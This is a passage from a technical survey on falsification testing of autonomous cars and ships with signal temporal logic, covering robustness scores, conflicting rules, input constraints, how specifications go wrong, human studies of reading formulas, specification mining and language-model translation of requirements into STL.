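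The sampled manoeuvres are spread evenly over a range of end speeds and positions rather than drawn from the car's own controller, so P measures how many feasible manoeuvres preserve the predicate, not how likely the real car is to do so. The score can also jump at the limit. For example, it might be 0.26 just before the cars stop sharing a lane and, if 60% of the predictions keep them apart, about −0.65 just afterwards. Its sign is still correct, but it may give a search little warning that a violation is close.

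Simulating 1,000 manoeuvres at every instant is slow, so Lin and colleagues trained a Gaussian process to predict the score from the current speeds, positions and lane distances. One prediction takes about 4 milliseconds. On recordings from German motorways, the predicted score's sign matched the predicate's truth value almost perfectly, but this is a weak test because the truth value is one of the model's inputs. The method was designed for planning a car's route through traffic, and its effect on a falsification search has not been measured.

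### Give-way rules at sea

Ships follow the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions. When two powered ships meet, one may have to give way while the other keeps its course and speed. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, encode three kinds of meeting, called crossing, head-on and overtaking. With their settings, the rule for the ship that must give way is roughly:

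always (if an encounter begins and lasts 60 s, then eventually[60,135] (course changed by 20°) and eventually[60,210] (no longer on a collision course))

Every predicate's margin is expressed in seconds. Distances are divided by the ship's maximum speed, angles by its maximum turning rate, and speed differences by its maximum acceleration. A margin of 1,500 m becomes 100 s at 15 m/s, and a margin of 20° becomes about 23 s. Each number approximates how quickly the ship could lose that margin in the worst case, so comparing distances with angles has a physical meaning.

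A ship can satisfy the rule vacuously by never encountering another vessel. The search therefore uses two scores, one for how far the run is from an encounter and one for how well the ship obeys the rule during it. If a run has no encounter, the search minimises the first score plus a very large constant; otherwise, it minimises the second. The constant ensures that every run with an encounter ranks ahead of every run without one.

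The other ship must follow its own rules, such as keeping its course and speed in a crossing. The study uses only two ships, because with three it is easy to create situations in which the tested ship must violate one rule to obey another.

### Training a ship on its failures

Müller and colleagues use these scenarios to train a neural controller by reinforcement learning. In each round, they search for scenarios in which the current controller breaks the rule, so the search has to find new weaknesses as the controller improves. The search starts from 16 random situations and runs up to 320 simulations for each. They add the resulting scenarios to a pool of 1,024, replacing the oldest ones, and train the controller on random draws from the pool.

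The comparison controller trained on random scenarios with the same reward, which includes a penalty for breaking the rule. The table shows averages over ten training runs per method. The ranges cover three search methods: CMA-ES, simulated annealing and particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidates towards the best points found so far.

| Test scenarios | Measure | Trained on random scenarios | Trained with falsification |
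|---|---|---|---|
| Random | An encounter occurred | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Random | Obeyed the rule, all runs | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Random | Obeyed the rule, runs with an encounter | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Random | Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Falsifying | Obeyed the rule, all runs | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |
| Falsifying | Obeyed the rule, runs with an encounter | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

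Most random scenarios contain no encounter and pass automatically, so the compliance rate over all runs shows little of the improvement. Non-vacuous compliance, which counts only runs with an encounter, rose from 78% to about 90%. But this measure can overstate the benefit of the new controllers. They got into encounters more often, so the share of all random runs with a violation fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%.

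The improvement also came with a large drop in how often the ship reached its goal. Some of this drop may be avoidable, because Müller and colleagues tuned the training settings for the comparison controller and reused them for the others. However, the falsifying test scenarios came from the pools built during training, which favours the controllers trained on those pools.

### Two rules and two scenarios

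A car has to obey many rules at once, so a search needs a way to compare runs that break different ones. Suppose the two rules are to stay more than 2 m from pedestrians and to stay on your own side of the centre line. In the first run, the car swerves around a pedestrian, keeping 3 m away but crossing the line by 1.5 m, so its margins on the two rules are 1 m and −1.5 m. In the second, the car stays in its lane and passes 1.5 m from the pedestrian and 0.3 m from the line, so its margins are −0.5 m and 0.3 m.

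| How the rules are combined | Swerve | Squeeze | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conjunction (minimum) | −1.5 | −0.5 | Swerve |
| Sum with equal weights | −0.5 | −0.2 | Swerve |
| Sum with the pedestrian weighted 3 to 1 | 1.5 | −1.2 | Squeeze |
| Pareto search | 1 and −1.5 | −0.5 and 0.3 | Both |
| Priority order, pedestrian first | 1, then −1.5 | −0.5, then 0.3 | Squeeze |

The conjunction ranks the swerve as the worse violation because 1.5 m is more than 0.5 m, although coming too close to a pedestrian is usually worse than crossing a line. Taking the minimum also hides the score for the other rule. Weights can correct the ranking, but with a weight of 3 the swerve scores above 0, so a search that relies on the sign would no longer count it as a violation.

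A Pareto search avoids weights by keeping every run that no other run beats. One run beats another if it has a lower margin for at least one rule and no higher margin for any. This suits a tester who wants a variety of failures. With a dozen rules, however, one run rarely beats another, so the comparison does little to guide the search.

A priority order compares runs by the most important rule first and uses the others only to break ties. In 2019, Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks, which rank rules this way but can leave some unranked relative to each other. Rulebooks were designed to choose between a car's possible actions, so breaking a rule is not always a failure. If a car could protect a pedestrian only by crossing a lane line, swerving was the right decision. To report the swerve as a failure, a tester would have to show that another manoeuvre would have satisfied both rules,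 which takes more than the score of a single run.

### Keeping disturbances plausible

The search also needs rules for the disturbances it chooses. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo, 2020) reports that, without constraints, Breach found violations of the speed limit of 120 in all 30 runs on the transmission benchmark, but the driver pressed throttle and brake at the same time in all but one of the counterexamples.

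They tested two main ways to enforce such a constraint. The first embeds it in the formula as "if the inputs respect the constraint, then the system meets the requirement". Only a plausible input that breaks the requirement can then score below 0. The second is a priority order with the score

10·⌈9p⌉ + 9q

Here p measures, from 0 to 1, how badly the inputs break the constraint, and q is the robustness of the requirement on the same scale, where 0 means a violation. The brackets round up to a whole number. Any input that breaks the constraint scores at least 10, and any other input scores at most 9, so the search first looks for plausible inputs.

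The rounding makes the score insensitive to small improvements, so lowering p from 0.10 to 0.05 leaves the first term at 10. The method also needs the largest possible robustness to compute q, which Zhang and colleagues estimate from a few samples and multiply by 1.5. If the estimate is too low, q can exceed 1, and a plausible input can score worse than an implausible one.

A variant of the priority order checks the input constraint first and skips the simulation if the inputs break it. The table shows successes out of 30 runs, each limited to 600 seconds. The last row is for the neural magnet controller.

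| Requirement | Constraint | Embedded in formula | Priority order | Priority order, skipping simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 | Never both pedals at once | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Speed does not stay between 50 and 60 | One pedal pressed over three times as hard as the other | 9 | 28 | 26 |
| Magnet settles near its target | Target never lower than 6 s earlier | 11 | 16 | 15 |

Across all 73 combinations of requirement and constraint, the embedded version succeeded in 910 of 2,190 runs (42%), the priority order in 868 (40%) and the variant in 850 (39%). These counts do not support the paper's conclusion that priority orders seem better on average.

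For simple constraints, the tester can avoid the problem by describing the disturbance differently. A single number between −325 and 100 could represent the brake when negative and the throttle when positive, so that no candidate applies both at once. LawBreaker similarly places vehicles only in lanes and junctions, although its search can put obstacles anywhere, including a meteorite on a pedestrian crossing.

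Constraints on other drivers are harder to build in, because their duties depend on what the tested car does. A tester can require that "if all other cars follow RSS, the tested car never collides", but has to simulate each run to find out whether the others complied. This requirement also excludes every crash that begins with another driver's mistake, even if a careful driver would have prevented it.

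## How can we tell whether a specification says what was meant?

We can test a specification on trajectories, for instance by checking that a known crash fails and a known harmless run passes. This works better than reading the formula carefully, since people often misjudge what a formula allows. No tool can fully settle whether a formula or a hand-written objective matches the intention behind it, because the intention is at best written down in ordinary English.

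### Too strict or too lax

The same requirement can be specified too strictly, so that harmless runs count as counterexamples, or too loosely, so that harmful runs pass.

A car has stopped at a crossing and must wait while a pedestrian spends 6 s crossing. An engineer writes this requirement as always[0,T] (speed < 0.1), with time counted from the stop. If T is 10 s, a car that waits 7 s and then drives over the empty crossing violates the formula. If T is 4 s, a car that moves off after 5 s and hits the pedestrian satisfies it.

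Thresholds cause similar errors. Under "always gap above 2 m", a car that parks 1.5 m from someone standing on the pavement counts as a counterexample. "Always gap above 0" can miss a collision if the simulator measures the gap from a camera 1.8 m behind the front bumper. In that simulator, a car that hits a pedestrian and stops 0.8 m later has a smallest gap of 1 m, so it passes with a score of 1.

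Swapping "always" and "eventually" can cause either error. Let the signal be the car's distance inside the edge of its lane, and consider two cars that are either 0.5 m inside the lane or 1 m outside it:

| Car | always[0,10] eventually[0,5] (in lane) | eventually[0,5] always[0,10] (in lane) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the lane once, from 7 to 9 s, to pass a parked van | 0.5 | −1 |
| Weaves out of the lane and back every 2 s | 0.5 | −1 |

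The first formula requires that the car is never more than 5 s away from being in its lane, which the weaving car also satisfies. The second requires the car to settle in its lane within 5 s and stay there for 10 s, which rules out passing the van. Neither formula distinguishes the two cars, so we need a different requirement, for example that a car stays in its lane for at least 5 s after returning to it.

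Hand-written objectives can fail in the same ways. If the simulator lists cyclists as vehicles, the smallest distance to a pedestrian doesn't change when the car hits a cyclist. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the score agrees with the formula.

Errors that make a specification too strict are easier to notice than errors that make it too lax, because the search returns a trajectory that someone can inspect rather than returning nothing. An overly strict specification can still hide failures, since a search that stops at a harmless counterexample may never reach a harmful one.

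### Can people check a formula by reading it?

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied how people read and write formulas in LTL, which has the same time words as STL but no seconds or measured quantities. They asked students on a logic course and researchers with LTL experience to translate short statements about, for example, three coloured lights. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

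| Group | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, a year later | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, and the most common writing error was a missing "always". In the running example, leaving out the outer "always" turns the brake-within-a-second requirement into

if gap < 15 then eventually[0,1] (braking ≥ 3)

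which applies only at time 0, when the pedestrian is still 20.4 m away. The formula scores 20.4 − 15 = 5.4 even if the brakes never work and the car hits the pedestrian at full speed. With the outer "always", the same crash scores −3.

Students also misread "until". About half of the first group, and nine of the eleven in the later group, took "x until y" to allow runs in which y never happens.

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can tell what an STL formula permits. Sixty-two adults, most without training in formal logic, saw maps from a capture-the-flag game, each with a formula that restricted a robot's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some permitted plan would lose, or no plan could satisfy the formula.

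On average, participants got 45% of 30 cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have averaged 33%, and always answering "valid" would have averaged about 50%, because half of the cases in the pool were valid.

Participants tended to accept formulas, and when a formula permitted a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. This is the more dangerous kind of error, because in falsification a harmful run would pass such a specification. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Replacing the symbols with English text or drawing the formula as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the text.

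In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, 55 people each judged ten formulas as valid or invalid. One group had to draw three winning trajectories before answering "valid", or one losing trajectory before answering "invalid". A second group did the same, with software checking whether each trajectory satisfied the formula. Accuracy was 66% for the first group, 67% for the second and 62% for a control group. These differences were not significant, and guessing would give 50%.

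Engineers who wrote the requirements for their own system may do better than volunteers with an unfamiliar game. But the formulas in both studies were shorter than many industrial requirements, so the results are a good reason not to rely only on reading a specification to check it.

None of the three studies tested hand-written objectives, so they don't show whether those are easier to check than formulas. A single quantity such as miss distance probably is, because it has a plain physical meaning. A weighted sum may be harder. For example, "miss distance plus half the average gap" can give a harmless creeping car a lower score than a collision, but a reader can't see this without knowing what average gaps are typical, which the expression doesn't include.

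### Templates and engineers' diagrams

A template is a formula with blanks. "Whenever A happens, B follows within T seconds" becomes

always (if A then eventually[0,T] B)

and the engineer fills in A, B and T. This prevents a missing "always" or a swapped pair of operators, but not a wrong deadline or threshold. The engineer can also pick the wrong template.

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues describe test engineers who build requirements as block diagrams in Simulink, next to the model of the system, instead of writing formulas. Each diagram outputs 1 while its requirement holds and 0 otherwise.

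The simplest way to connect such a diagram to a falsifier is to log its output as a signal "ok" and require always (ok > 0.5). The verdict is correct, but the only possible scores are 0.5 and −0.5. If "ok" represents the brake-at-once rule, a run in which the pedestrian stays 40 m away scores 0.5, and so does a run in which the car begins braking just in time. The margin is lost because the diagram compares the gap with 15 m internally and outputs only whether the rule holds.

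Lidén Eddeland and colleagues' translator works backwards from the diagram's output to the original signals and builds an STL formula from the comparisons it finds. This gives the search a graded score. A block that switches between two limits produces two cases, and the cases multiply when blocks are combined. Three such switches feeding one "and" block give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. To keep the formulas readable, the researchers provide common time patterns as ready-made blocks with known translations.

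Diagrams can also misstate a requirement. A Simulink requirement cannot use future signal values, so "the engine always stays below 4,500 rpm" needs a block that stores whether the limit has held so far. If an engineer sets that block's starting value to 0 instead of 1, every run fails from the first instant, and a faithful translation into STL would preserve the mistake.

### Learning a formula from examples

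Specification mining infers a formula from recorded trajectories. Some methods only fill in the numbers in a template, while others also learn the formula's structure (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022, *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*).

Suppose an engineer has the template "if the gap is below 15 m, the car brakes at 3 m/s² or more within T seconds" and three good drives in which the car took 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4 s. Any T of at least 1.4 s fits these drives, including 60 s, which would permit almost anything. Bartocci and colleagues call this risk over-generalisation. Choosing the tightest value, 1.4 s, avoids it but makes the slowest recorded response the limit. A bad drive with a response time of 1.7 s would narrow the choice to values of at least 1.4 s but less than 1.7 s.

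A more basic problem for falsification is that a mined formula describes what a system did, which may not be what it should do. If the recordings come from the car under test and it always brakes too late, the formula will permit late braking. Having a person label examples as good or bad reduces this problem, but only for situations that occur in the recordings. Fan and Kong review 14 recent methods in *Survey of Signal Temporal Logic Specification Mining*, and 12 of them learn from a fixed set of trajectories and cannot request new ones.

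The recordings may also be wrong. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) note that earlier methods allow for wrong labels but assume the traces are accurate. Their method for LTL considers every version of a trace that differs from the recording in at most a fixed number of true/false values. It then looks for a short formula that fits at least one version of each trace, though a permitted share of traces may not fit.

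Mining can also help find out what a person means. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) starts from a large set of candidate formulas, again in a version of LTL, and shows the user an execution that some of them accept and others reject. The user only says whether that execution is acceptable, and the program discards every formula that classifies it differently. In the lane example, it would be enough to show a run with a single lane departure and ask whether it should pass. Judging one run is much easier than the task Siu and colleagues set, in which participants had to consider every run that a formula permits.

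### Translation by language models

Large language models can translate English requirements into STL. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, tested seven Qwen models on 500 requirements for driver assistance, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. The best model got 89.0% right in one pass, and the smallest got 6.8%.

These examples of typical errors come from two of the smaller models:

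| Requirement | What the model wrote | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A blind stays closed for 5 minutes | It is closed at some point in the 5 minutes | Too lax |
| The service brake or the parking brake is always available | Both are always available | Too strict |
| A fan runs for the next 240 s | It runs forever | Too strict |
| A robot stands still for 15 minutes, then collects and delivers food below a speed limit | It is still at some point in the first 15 s | Too lax |

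Part of the gap between 89% and 100% comes from incomplete requirements. In 43 of the 500, something necessary was missing from the English, such as a threshold or a deadline. A model that never guessed a missing value correctly could reach at most 91.4%.

Ye and Yin therefore add a feedback loop. A second step translates the formula back into English without access to the original requirement. The user compares this restatement with what they meant and either accepts it or explains what is wrong, for up to ten rounds. With this loop, the four strongest models reached 98.0% to 99.2%. The smallest model rose only to 7.8%, because it could not act on the corrections.

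In this test, a program built from language models took the user's role and decided which formulas were acceptable. Experts later reviewed 634 formulas that the program had accepted and confirmed 629. On 81 requirements with nested time conditions, the four strongest models scored between 91.4% and 98.8%. The remaining errors mostly attached a condition to the wrong time, which is hard to spot because all the names and numbers in the formula are correct.

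Real users accepted the result in 154 of 160 sessions with the four strongest models, but their acceptance does not prove that the formulas are right. Participants in the study by Siu and colleagues also read formulas in English and still overlooked losing plans. Comparing a restatement with what one meant is easier, but it only catches mistakes in things the user has thought about, so someone who forgot about cyclists will accept a restatement that leaves them out.

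### When a search finds nothing

If a search finds no counterexample, none of the simulated runs violated the encoded requirement. There may still be violations that the requirement doesn't capture, that the simulator can't reproduce, that occur only under disturbances outside the range searched, or that the search would have found with more simulations.

The range of disturbances is easy to overlook. In the running example, with unchanged braking, the car hits the pedestrian if they step out more than 0.3 s later. A search limited to delays from 0 to 0.25 s will never find a collision, however many simulations it runs. Its lowest score for "always gap above 0" would be 0.4 m, at a delay of 0.25 s. A lowest score at the edge of a range suggests widening the range, if larger values are realistic. The spacing of control points can also hide violations. If throttle and brake can change only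 every five seconds, the search cannot test a driver who taps the brake for one second.

Simulation budgets that sound large can leave much of the search space unexplored. If 1,500 uniformly random simulations find no violation, violations probably occupy less than 0.2% of the search space. But with ten inputs, a region that spans 54% of each input's range occupies only about 0.2% of the space (0.54¹⁰). The estimate also depends on uniform random sampling, so it doesn't apply to a guided search.

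An unsuccessful search is hard to interpret without the exact formula or objective, the simulator and its version, the range and format of every input, the search method and the number of simulations. It also helps to know the lowest score and the trajectory that produced it. A lowest score of 0.1 m is a reason to search more nearby, while 10 m is more reassuring, though less so if the system has a learned component that can fail abruptly.

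### Testing the specification itself

The easiest test needs no simulator. An engineer writes down a few short trajectories with known verdicts, such as a crash, a near miss and an ordinary stop, and computes their scores. Without its outer "always", the brake-within-a-second formula fails this test because a crash without any braking scores 5.4. Pairs of runs on either side of a limit, such as waiting 5 s and 7 s for a pedestrian who needs 6 s, can reveal wrong time bounds.

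A second test is to plant a fault in the system under test, for example by disconnecting the brakes or delaying them by half a second, and run the full search. This also tests the input ranges and the search method. If the search can't find a collision in a car without brakes, its failure to find one in the real car is little evidence that the real car is safe. A subtle fault is a harder test than a gross one, so both are worth planting.

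For requirements of the form "if A then B", the tester should count the runs in which A happened, because the others satisfy the requirement vacuously. If A happened in no runs, the tester can run the falsifier on "A never happens". A counterexample is a run in which A happens, from which the search for a violation of B can start. If the falsifier finds no such run, the original requirement remains untested.

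Finally, a tester can judge every run again by a second measure, which needs no further simulations. A counterexample without contact or a dangerously small gap suggests that the formula is too strict, unless it is meant to forbid risky behaviour that happened to end well. A collision among the passing runs suggests that the formula is too lax, unless it is meant to allow crashes the car did not cause. In the running example, this check would flag the run with a 0.4 s delay, which ends in a collision but satisfies the brake-within-a-second formula with a score of 2.2. The second measure should use a different signal from the formula. If both use the gap measured from the camera, both will miss the same collision, but the simulator's contact detection would register it.
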